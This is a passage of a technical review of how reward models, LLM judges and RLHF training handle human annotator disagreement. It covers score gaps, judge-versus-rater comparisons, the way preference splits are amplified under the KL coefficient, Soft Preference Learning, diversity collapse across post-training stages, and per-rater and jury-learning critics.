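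A wide gap can mislead too. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes an item that 60% of people label one way and 40% the other. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has a calibration error of zero on this item, because calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, and the majority label counts as right. The model's confidence would be the same if everyone had agreed, so it doesn't show that 40% of people disagree with the label.

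### Score gaps and verdicts on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 whether critics tell these cases apart. They trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from an eight-billion-parameter language model. Some learned from one combined label per item and others from pooled labels. The researchers then measured the gap between the higher and lower scores on 500 new pairs from each collection. They also had an LLM judge, which could declare a tie, compare responses from both collections.

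| Raters' view of the pair | Reward model's average gap (HelpSteer2) | Judge names a winner (HelpSteer2) | Judge names a winner (MultiPref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 1.57 | 64.6% | 73.1% |
| Raters disagreed | 1.22 | 57.3% | 73.8% |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite responses | 1.34 | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.86 | 51.9% | 42.6% |

(The gaps come from a reward model that predicts ratings from 1 to 5 and learned from combined labels. The strongly opposed pairs are also part of the row above them.)

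The score gap was 1.57 when raters agreed and 1.22 when they disagreed. On the pairs with the strongest opposition, however, it was 1.34, which is 85% of the gap on agreed pairs and wider than the gap on disputed pairs in general. The gaps were narrowest on ties.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a narrow gap could serve as a warning that raters disagree. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that strongly divides raters has a narrower gap than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. A perfect warning would score 1 and a coin flip 0.5. The single-score reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, while critics that output a spread of scores scored as high as 0.65.

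The ties are a likely reason the result fell slightly below chance. A developer who sent every narrow-gap pair for review would collect many pairs whose responses raters rated about equally, and would miss many real disputes.

Training on pooled labels did not make a small score gap a useful warning of disagreement, because it narrowed the gaps for both agreed pairs and ties. On HelpSteer2, the average gap fell from 1.57 to 0.68 on agreed pairs and from 0.86 to 0.34 on ties. Bradley-Terry critics trained on pooled labels had an AUROC of 0.49 on HelpSteer2 and 0.44 on MultiPref. The arithmetic of the pet prompt is correct for a pair whose votes the critic has already seen, but on a new pair the critic has to infer from the text alone whether people will disagree, which these critics had not learned to do.

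A larger critic also strongly favoured one response on close calls. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an off-the-shelf critic with 27 billion parameters, gave its favoured response an average 84% chance of winning on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, and 76% on pairs that most raters had called a tie.

The LLM judge named a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs that divided raters as on pairs they agreed on. It named one far less often on ties, so it could detect when two responses were similar in quality. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner slightly less often when raters disagreed, but not when they disagreed strongly.

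Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would declare a tie when people are likely to disagree. That would stop one side from winning by default, but a developer could not then tell a dispute from a pair of equally good answers. A separate label for disputes would avoid this.

The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of response. On pairs that divided raters, where one response complied with a provocative request and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both responses refused, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help usually beat one that didn't (77% to 12%), and one that simply said it couldn't help usually lost. For ambiguous requests, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while answers that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94.

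Zhang and colleagues then examined WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to score answers to real users' requests. Nobody had collected a panel's votes on these prompts, so the researchers used one of their distributional critics to find the 50 most likely to divide people, and classified those by hand. In 21 of them, people could disagree about whether the model should comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. In six others, one model had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other model's response in five. The sample is small, and the disagreement was predicted, not measured. A benchmark's designers may also have good reasons to reward compliance. But a developer whose model refuses whenever some users would want it to will get a lower score, and nothing in that score will show that the loss comes from a disputed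 policy rather than worse answers.

### When a judge seems to outdo the raters

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the method of comparison can make a judge seem to settle disputes well. In some comparisons, judges agree with the group's verdict on disputed items more closely than people agree with each other. A developer might cite such results to argue that a judge need not flag disputes if it settles them well.

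They reanalysed ratings from three software engineering tasks. In one task, six people had rated how well each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change to their code) explained the reason for the change. The scale ran from 0 to 4, and on 200 of the messages the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Comparison | All 400 messages | The 200 disputed messages |
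|---|---|---|
| Raters with each other | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One rater with the median of the other five | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with the median of all six | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the median of all six | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 with the median of all six | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The comparison on the disputed messages favors GPT-4, which scores more than 0.2 higher than the raters, because it is compared with their median while they are compared with one another. A median smooths out individual quirks, so almost anyone will agree with it more closely than with a single person. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the others, GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.06, which is not statistically significant, and the three newer models scored slightly below the raters.

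A held-out rater is a fairer comparison, but sorting items by disagreement causes another problem. Suppose three people rate a code summary 1, 3 and 5, and a judge rates it 3. The judge matches the median exactly, while the people who gave it 1 and 5 are each three points from the median of the other two ratings. The summary counts as disputed only because its raters are far apart, so they are bound to do badly on it, but sorting by their disagreement doesn't push the judge's rating away from the middle.

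He and colleagues showed this effect by using a human as the judge. Three people had rated each code summary. When all three gave different ratings for how well a summary covered the code's content, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out rater by 0.43 in both Java and Python. The researchers then had one of the three people act as the judge, and counted a summary as disputed if the other two disagreed. This human judge led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries, and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. The human judge was an ordinary panel member with no special skill at settling disputes, so a lead of this kind isn't evidence that the model has such skill.

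The newer models, which He and colleagues also tested on the code summaries and on ratings of code readability, did not consistently improve on the older judges. All three tasks are technical and use numerical ratings, so the results may not carry over to preference pairs about pets or politics. The flaw in the comparison is general, though. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), for example, sorts chatbot replies by how many of five people gave the winning label. It reports that human agreement falls from 0.69 where three or four people agreed to 0.47 where only two did, while the figure for an LLM judge using a rating scale falls only from 0.38 to 0.34. Some of the drop in human agreement follows automatically from sorting the replies this way.

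In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) test whether a model can replace human annotators by comparing it with a held-out person. They ask whether the model's labels are at least as good as a person's, after allowing for the model's lower cost. At least one model passed on nine of their ten datasets. A model that passes could replace one member of a five-person panel, but not necessarily all five, since five copies of one model would seldom reproduce a three-to-two split.

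He and colleagues propose a summary score for developers who need one number to rank judges. It gives most weight to items on which people agree, and an item rated 1, 3 and 5 can get none. That is sensible for a ranking, but a judge that can't handle contested cases could still score very well, and He and colleagues recommend keeping human review for those cases.

### Asking a model to predict the split

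In the experiments described so far, the judge had to give a verdict or a rating, and nobody asked it whether people would disagree. A model that names a winner might still be able to estimate how people's votes would split.

Ni and colleagues gave language models the raters' guidelines and asked what share of people would apply a given label to a post, or prefer a given chatbot response. They calculated disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is that share, so it is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.25 for an even split. They then correlated predicted disagreement with actual disagreement.

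For hate speech, the best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with disagreement among raters. For preferences between HelpSteer2 responses, the closest task to a critic's work, the best correlation was only 0.23. In 95% of comparisons, predictions tracked disagreement better when the researchers asked the model to state the share in words than when they sampled ten answers and counted them.

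Training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, seemed to make models worse at predicting how people disagree. Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models trained this way with ordinary RLHF models built on the same base. On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models came closer to the true split in only 18% of comparisons. Forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped. But ordinary models predicted better when they reasoned step by step before answering, so reasoning itself is probably not the cause. The researchers read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model answered as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the other took people's different backgrounds into account.

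Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human labels often beat the large ones, which Ni and colleagues take as evidence that such labels are valuable. The hate speech results support this convincingly, with a correlation of 0.55, but the HelpSteer2 results do not. On the most divided HelpSteer2 pairs, the small models' estimates of the vote were off by only about 0.1, but a model that always answered "50%" would do as well on any three-to-two split. On a random sample of pairs, their correlations with actual disagreement were 0.00 and 0.02. These low correlations fit the reward models' near-chance AUROC and suggest that disagreement over chatbot responses is hard to predict from the text.

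Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in emotion labels. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, they drew 40 answers per text from each of four models and compared the spread of those answers with the spread of human labels on 2,000 Reddit comments. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24, against 0.47 for a small model fine-tuned on human labels. The researchers stress that people differ because they have different backgrounds and read the context differently, whereas one model's repeated answers vary because the software picks its words partly at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, but different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. A developer who tests a judge by running it twice will therefore tend to underestimate how open the question is.

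Lail tested GPT-5.6-terra in August 2026 and found the same weakness. The earlier results might otherwise have been out of date, since Ni and colleagues used models from early 2025 or before, and those of Inoshita and colleagues were small. Lail used 3,113 pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the model had to predict how the 100 votes would divide. Its predictions were off by about three times the difference between one random half of the raters and the other, which is roughly like predicting a split of 70, 20 and 10 when the real one is 47, 43 and 10. The model's stated confidence still averaged above 90 out of 100.

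In a second experiment, the model predicted the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. With no information about a die, its average stated confidence was 91. When the description included only the fact that the die was weighted, its confidence dropped to 0.4, although its error was almost the same. So a developer can't make up for a missing signal by having the judge report its confidence.

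Lail proposes learning from existing human labels how far to trust the judge on each item, and sending experts the items where the judge probably lacks information. On ChaosNLI, this removed 83% more error per expert label than choosing the items with the greatest total uncertainty, but choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well.

### Models that hesitate where people differ

Other recent studies seem to point the opposite way. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, had three law-trained people answer 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions. A typical question was whether the opinion treats law as bound up with morality or separate from it. The annotators and ten models could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say".

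Every model chose "Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three gave different answers. For most models, the most common disagreement with a human was that the person chose a side and the model did not. These models were not overconfident in the way that Zhang's judge was.

However, there were only three options, so whenever all three annotators gave different answers, one of them must have chosen "Hard to Say". The models may have been responding to opinions that give little evidence either way. The results from Zheng and colleagues don't show whether the models were uncertain because a passage was vague or because they detected that two lawyers would read a clear passage in opposite ways.

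In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared disagreement among models with disagreement among people. Thirteen models and three doctoral students labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, for example by whether a text was about taxes. For each text, the researchers measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that chose one of the two labels. In the studies with more reliable human labels, this measure averaged 0.075 on texts where the students agreed and 0.250 where they disagreed. The other studies showed nearly the same rise.

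Models tend to disagree on the texts that divide people, but 0.250 is about what two dissenting models out of thirteen would produce. Even on these texts, most of the models usually gave the same answer, so a developer using one model as a judge would usually have seen no sign that the text was contested.

Nakamura and colleagues also found that much of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. For the task of judging whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics, they rewrote the guidelines with fuller definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models' answers also moved closer to the students'. By the definition used here, many of those splits were never contested cases, because the students did not keep their opposing answers once the question was clear.

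### What would reconcile the findings

The results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Zheng and Nakamura and their colleagues compared averages over groups of items, while Ni and Inoshita and their colleagues measured how well a model tracks disagreement on individual items. A correlation of 0.2 is too weak to flag individual cases reliably, but across a thousand items it can produce a clear difference between group averages. Both sets of results can therefore be true of the same model.

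The cause of the disagreement probably also matters. A vague guideline or a missing fact leaves traces in the text that a model can respond to. A dispute over taste or values depends on who the raters are, so one group could agree about a pair of responses that divides another. The pet prompt contains no sign that two of these five raters see no cruelty in a firm hand on a collar. If this explanation is right, models should give uncertain scores to ambiguous items but decisive scores to many of the items that meet the strict definition of a contested case.

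The fourth premise therefore holds for the score that a developer normally sees. Narrow score gaps don't reliably show where raters disagree, and neither do a judge's ties or its stated confidence. Developers can recover some information about where people differ by asking a model for the expected share of votes, offering it a "hard to say" option or comparing several different models, but a pipeline that passes on one number per response uses none of these methods.

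A direct test would give the same models the same items and vary only the form of the answer. Each item would need dozens of raters, with repeat ratings and stated reasons to rule out indecision and misreadings as causes of disagreement. Lail needed a dataset with many labels per item and items that vary in how familiar they are to the judge, but reports that no public dataset has both.

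## What training against the critic does to a split of opinion

The fifth premise of the argument against the single score is that training against the critic turns the result into fixed behaviour. If three of five raters prefer answer A to answer B and the critic scores A slightly higher, training with a common setting of the KL coefficient can produce a policy that gives B about once in 59 attempts, rather than the two in five that would match the raters' split.

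### From a share of raters to a share of answers

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this for a prompt with two responses. Suppose that a developer pools the labels and that a share p of raters prefers A to B. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest where

σ(r(A) − r(B)) = p

This makes e^r(A) proportional to p and e^r(B) proportional to 1 − p.

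The policy that maximises the standard training objective is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the best policy because the objective for any policy π works out as a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match. Replacing the scores with the raters' shares gives

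π*(A) ∝ π_ref(A) · p^(1/β)

π*(B) ∝ π_ref(B) · (1 − p)^(1/β)

The trained policy's probability of writing a response is proportional to the starting model's probability of writing it, multiplied by the share of raters who prefer it raised to the power 1/β. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write responses A and B, and β is 0.1, so the power is 10. If raters split 60/40 in favor of A, the odds among them are 1.5 to 1. Raising 1.5 to the tenth power gives about 58, so the trained policy writes A 98.3% of the time. With an 80/20 split, odds of 4 to 1 become about a million to one, and the policy writes A 99.9999% of the time.

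| Raters' split | Policy's share for A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end of that range, a 51–49 split among raters is enough to nearly eliminate the minority's answer.

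The starting model can still limit how far training moves the policy. Suppose it listed methods of physical discipline 99 times out of 100 and refused once. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 vote for refusing would raise the refusal rate from 1% to only about 37%, while an 80/20 vote would raise it to 99.99%.

### Majority labels lose the size of the split

Majority labels record a three-to-two vote and a four-to-one vote identically, and fitting them more closely widens the gap between the critic's scores for A and B without limit. As the gap grows, the policy's share of A answers approaches 100% in both cases. In practice, fitting stops at a finite gap. If that gap is 1 and β = 0.1, the policy writes B about once in 22,000 answers for either vote.

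At β = 0.1 pooling doesn't help the minority much either, since few users would notice the difference between 98.3% and 99.9999%. But with pooled labels the developer can still raise β. At β = 0.5, A gets 69% of answers after the 60/40 vote and 94% after the 80/20 vote. With majority labels, A gets the same share after both votes, whatever the value of β.

(This applies when several people rate each item. If one rater labels each of many similar prompts, as happened with most of the InstructGPT data, about 40% of the labels will favour the minority's kind of answer, and the critic can learn the split from the collection as a whole.)

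### What the formula assumes

The formula describes the optimum, which a real training run may not reach. Developers stop training after a limited number of steps, and a policy that rarely writes B gets few chances to learn about it.

It also assumes only two possible responses. A real policy could write a third, such as one that refuses to list methods but explains how to restrain a dog safely. Slocum and colleagues extend the result to many responses, if the Bradley-Terry model can represent the raters' preferences. This condition rules out cycles and many other patterns. The relevant share is then the proportion of people who like a response best. In one of their examples, 55% of people think the best way to reduce income inequality is a higher minimum wage, while 20%, 15% and 10% favor three other policies. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the model would choose one of those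 three about once in 23,000 answers, although 45% of people prefer them.

The third assumption, that the critic fits the raters' votes, is the most doubtful, given the results from Zhang and colleagues. The large off-the-shelf critic they tested averaged 76% even on pairs that most raters had called a tie. Training amplifies the critic's mistakes just as much as it amplifies real majorities, so if the critic scores such a pair at exactly 76%, the formula at β = 0.1 gives the favoured response 99.999% of answers.

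Values of β are also hard to compare between projects, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

### Separating variety from the starting model

Slocum and colleagues trace the amplification to the KL penalty, which does two jobs with one coefficient. It can be written as

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy writes things the starting model would rarely write. Lowering β to let the policy move away from the starting model therefore also lowers the reward for variety.

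Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own coefficient. The policy maximises

E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

and for two responses the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

where p is again the share who prefer that response. Setting α equal to β brings back ordinary RLHF. If the starting probabilities are equal, setting α to 1 reproduces the raters' split exactly, and an α of 0.2 turns 60/40 into about 88/12.

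The usual way to get more variety is to raise the sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities of each next word and soon produces nonsense. Soft Preference Learning instead evens out the probabilities of whole responses. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate critic and in theory has the same optimum as training against one. They also fine-tuned the model with a version of Soft Preference Learning built the same way. This version gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of measures. In a separate test on hard school mathematics problems, it solved 10% more problems than DPO when each model had 128 attempts. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, where the most likely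 approach usually works.

However, quality fell as α approached 1 (full proportionality), and the method worked best somewhere between that and ordinary RLHF. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the labels may be one reason. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. If 40% of raters missed the mistake in the response that offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes for the wrong problem, a proportional policy would repeat the mistake in 40% of its answers. The sharpened policy at β = 0.1 would repeat it in 1.7%, because sharpening favors the majority's judgment, as the majority vote does in Condorcet's theorem.

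The formula suggests another reason. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, if the starting model would write one response a million times less often than another, the policy begins only about four times less likely to write it. That weakens the policy's tendency to write ordinary, fluent text, along with any bias it inherited from the starting model.

Users may not want proportional answers on contested questions either. A policy that matched the pet vote would refuse three out of five owners and give the other two the list, for no reason to do with the owners themselves. A consistent answer that acknowledges the dispute might serve all five better. Variety is easier to justify for stories, or for questions with several good answers.

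### Simulated raters who disagree

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested how different levels of disagreement among raters affect real training runs. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. For each of six pairs of values, they trained critics to favour one side and then trained a version of Llama 3.1 against those critics.

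The raters were simulated. In one condition every label favoured the chosen side. In the others, the researchers reversed the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. They then asked the trained model new questions with neutral wording and counted how often it found the chosen side's answer more likely. (Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so the values below are converted.)

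| Simulated raters | Chosen side preferred, KL coefficient 0.2 | KL coefficient 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 52% | 92% |
| 75/25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55/45 | 47% | 70% |

The model hardly moved towards the chosen side when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was strong. When the penalty was weak, a 75/25 split had the same effect as unanimity, and even a 55/45 split shifted the model noticeably.

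Much of the amplification had already happened in the critic. The critics trained on 75/25 labels had learned which side usually won, and they gave the majority's side the higher score on 83% to 100% of new questions, depending on the values and topics involved. The 55/45 critics favoured the majority's side on about two-thirds of new questions, close to the trained policy's 70%.

The critics' typical score gaps were between 0.03 and 0.26, well below the 1.10 that a perfect fit to a 75/25 split would produce. But a KL coefficient of 0.001 multiplies the gap by a thousand, so at the exact optimum even a gap of 0.03 would be decisive.

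These percentages count questions, so they don't measure how often the policy would give the minority's answer if asked the same question repeatedly. They therefore support the general pattern of amplification but don't test the formula's exact numbers. The disagreement was also random, with no group of simulated raters holding a consistent opposing view. Each critic learned from only about 220 to 250 preference pairs, and the researchers ran each configuration once. In most of the RLHF runs, the models also put less than 40% of their probability on the two answer letters the test compared. However, when the models trained on unanimous labels answered in their own words, they also moved further towards the chosen side as the penalty weakened.

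### Giving the other view on request

A narrow default does less harm if users can override it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. They use the term "steerability" for the ability to take a requested perspective, and found that one-sided training can damage it.

The clearest results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers without a critic. Before training, Llama 3.1 could follow instructions to take either side on 88% of new questions. After three passes through one-sided examples, it could do so on 0.9%. Its success at recognising which answer matched which view also fell, from 76% to 11%. RLHF and DPO caused losses too, and these came faster when the KL penalty was weaker.

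The multiple-choice test exaggerates the damage. The same fine-tuned models were also asked to write free answers giving the view opposed to their training. An LLM judge rated how well they followed this request at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, down from 6.3. A score of 4 would mean they had ignored the instruction, so they could still argue for the other side, though less faithfully.

The loss is also largely reversible. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the fine-tuned models to recognise which answer fitted which view. Steerability rose to 95%, while the models still preferred the trained side on 90% of neutral questions. A developer can therefore keep a default and still let people who reject it steer the model towards another view.

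The researchers also propose penalising a policy when the mix of views in its answers departs from a target. In early tests, the penalty moved the mix closer to the target for one pair of values, but for another pair the policy learned to favour one side. Someone still has to choose the target, which again raises the question of whose views should count and by how much.

### Real raters and five ways to handle their disagreement

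In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender, on qualities including toxicity and emotional awareness. They then used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the ratings, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers.

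The choice of raters made a measurable difference. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini produced these emotional awareness scores. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware, so the gaps may partly reflect which groups' standards GPT-4o-mini's scoring matches.

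The rating scale mattered slightly more. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning. The reduction was 0.225 when the same ratings were collapsed to three points and 0.198 when they were collapsed to two. The treatment of disagreement made the largest difference of the three.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
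| Mean rating | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that preserving it makes models safer. But the mean rating did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also reduces each item to one number. The majority rating may have done badly simply because many items had no majority. Each item had about three raters and five possible ratings, and the researchers broke ties at random. That would often have amounted to picking one rater, which explains why those two methods gave such similar results.

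The training sets also differed in size. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 judgements on 1,761 items, but raters agreed fully on only about 15% of the items. The poor result from training only on items with full agreement may therefore be mostly due to a shortage of data.

The study measured toxicity from one answer per prompt, with random sampling turned off, so it can't show whether the models became less varied or stopped giving the minority's answer. It does show that how a developer handles disagreement among raters can change a model more than whether the developer uses men's or women's ratings.

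### Where variety disappears

Narrow outputs also have causes other than critics and preference data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured output variety after each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of models with openly released weights and training data. They drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much they differed in meaning.

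The Think and Instruct versions went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
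| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, on examples written by only two other models. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources, and it lost less variety than Think at that stage but more during DPO. Think's small drop during DPO doesn't show that DPO is harmless, because Think had little variety left to lose by then. The same training method can have very different effects depending on the training that came before it.

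Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on a programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. This check isn't possible for contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes disputed topics, Think lost 78% of its variety in meaning. Its answers still often contradicted one another, so the measure can't show which opinions disappeared, if any.

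Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found further evidence that supervised fine-tuning is enough to make a model's output less varied. In their own training runs, which used no critic, the more closely a model fitted the example answers, the less its stories varied in features such as setting and genre. Training on more examples reduced the variety further. They also compared released models of different sizes. Larger models' stories were more varied than smaller models' before post-training but less varied after it. Those models had also gone through preference training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

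### How much the critic is responsible for

In Olmo 3, the preference stage accounts for 23 of the 66 percentage points that Instruct lost, or about a third, and for very little of Think's loss. Those 23 points don't measure how much human disagreement a critic erased, because DPO has no separate critic and the preference pairs came from automated methods, including judgements by GPT models, rather than from a panel of human raters.

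Slocum's derivation also assigns responsibility differently from the argument against the single score. A critic that fits pooled labels perfectly still contains the 60/40 split, and the training objective amplifies it. A developer could therefore change the result without changing the critic, by adjusting β or rewarding variety separately. Majority labels, by contrast, remove the information about the split before the critic is trained. The simulated experiment fell between these two cases, because the labels contained the 75/25 split but the critics scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question.

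The critic has a clearer influence on which answers survive training than on how many do. Dierking and colleagues started from the same model each time and, when the KL penalty was weak, could move it towards either side by reversing the critic's training labels. Supervised fine-tuning on one-sided examples can also move a model towards one side. But if the examples favour neither side, the critic's scores can determine which one the model takes, and a small difference in score may be enough.

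## Critics that predict each rater separately

A per-rater critic predicts what each rater would say about a response and combines the predictions only at the end. The separate predictions can show that two of five raters would object to the response, which a single score can't show. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) described the version that later studies usually start from, for subjective tasks such as recognising hate speech and emotion.

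### How the critic learns

The critic first uses a language model, called the encoder, to convert a text into a list of numbers that represents its content. All raters share the encoder, so it learns from everyone's labels. Each rater also has a separate head, a small output layer that uses these numbers to predict that rater's label.

Training minimises a loss that Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of such methods, give in this general form:

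L = Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ A(i)} ℓ(y_ij, p_j(x_i))

Here x_i is an item, A(i) is the set of raters who labelled it, y_ij is rater j's label and p_j(x_i) is the prediction from rater j's head. The penalty ℓ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the head gave to the rater's label. The inner sum covers only the raters who labelled the item, so if two raters out of a hundred did, training on it updates only their two heads and the shared encoder.

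The systems described below label or rate single texts, but the same loss would work for preference pairs if each head produced its own rater's score for each response. Suppose that, on the pet prompt, three heads predict a 90%, 80% and 90% chance that their raters prefer A, and the other two predict 20% and 10%. The total penalty is 0.76. A critic with a single score can't get below 3.37 on the same five votes, because it has to make the same prediction for raters who voted differently.

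Separate heads become impractical when there are many raters. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) mention a hate-speech collection with more than 8,000 raters, and an emotion collection in which some people labelled 3 texts and others 4,800. The usual alternative is to learn a profile (a short list of numbers) for each rater and have one shared network predict a label from the text and the profile. Raters who tend to agree end up with similar profiles, so the critic can use one person's labels to improve its predictions for another.

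### The last step can undo the rest

A critic loses the disagreement its heads have learned if it outputs only their average or majority vote. The five predictions for the pet prompt average 58%, but five heads that each predicted 58% would have the same average. The average therefore again can't distinguish two firmly opposed groups from a slight preference that everyone shares. *Dealing with Disagreements* takes a majority vote among the heads, which turns the pet prompt back into a plain win for A.

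A developer can avoid this by keeping all the predictions or reporting how much they vary. (Some critics learn to predict the spread of ratings directly, without any record of who gave which label.) But some tasks need a single verdict, such as whether to remove a comment, and then someone has to decide how much weight to give each rater's predicted label.

### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that makes the developer decide openly whose ratings count. The developer specifies who should fill each seat on a jury of, say, twelve, for example a woman, a conservative or a particular rater. The system randomly draws raters who fit the descriptions, predicts how toxic each would find a comment on a scale from 0 to 4, and averages the twelve predictions.

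Because the jurors vary from draw to draw, the system repeats the process, 100 times in the researchers' tests, and uses the median of the juries' averages as its verdict. The median limits the influence of an unusual jury or of a few raters whom the model predicts badly, but it can't correct a mistake that affects most of the jurors. The system also reports what share of the juries reached the opposite verdict.

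Gordon and colleagues based the model on recommender systems, which predict how one person would rate a film. The model combines a representation of the comment with profiles of the individual rater and each group the rater belongs to. A film recommender can also use other viewers' ratings of the same film, but a toxicity critic has to score comments that nobody has rated, so it relies on the text and on how each person rated similar comments.

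The training data consisted of 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each. The 17,280 raters had each rated at least 20 comments. The researchers tested what the profiles contributed by comparing predictions on comments that were not in the training data.

| What the model used | Average error on one person's rating |
|---|---|
| The comment only | 0.90 |
| The comment and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
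| The comment, the groups and the individual | 0.61 |

About a third of the improvement came from knowing a rater's group, and the rest came from knowing the individual rater. The improvement was largest for the groups that the ordinary model predicted worst. Jury learning reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters.

Some of that gain may come from learning how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on toxicity ratings in which adding a fixed correction for each rater made predictions of individuals' ratings far more accurate. Such a correction wouldn't help predict which of two responses a rater prefers, because it raises or lowers both scores equally. The gain for a per-rater reward model could therefore be much smaller.

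Predicting each rater separately helped even when the goal was to predict the average rating. On 550 comments with ten raters each, the error on the mean rating was 0.27 for jury learning and 0.41 for the ordinary model. Jury learning had an advantage because it was given the identities of the ten people who rated each comment, and the mean of so few ratings depends heavily on who the raters are.

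### One comment, two juries

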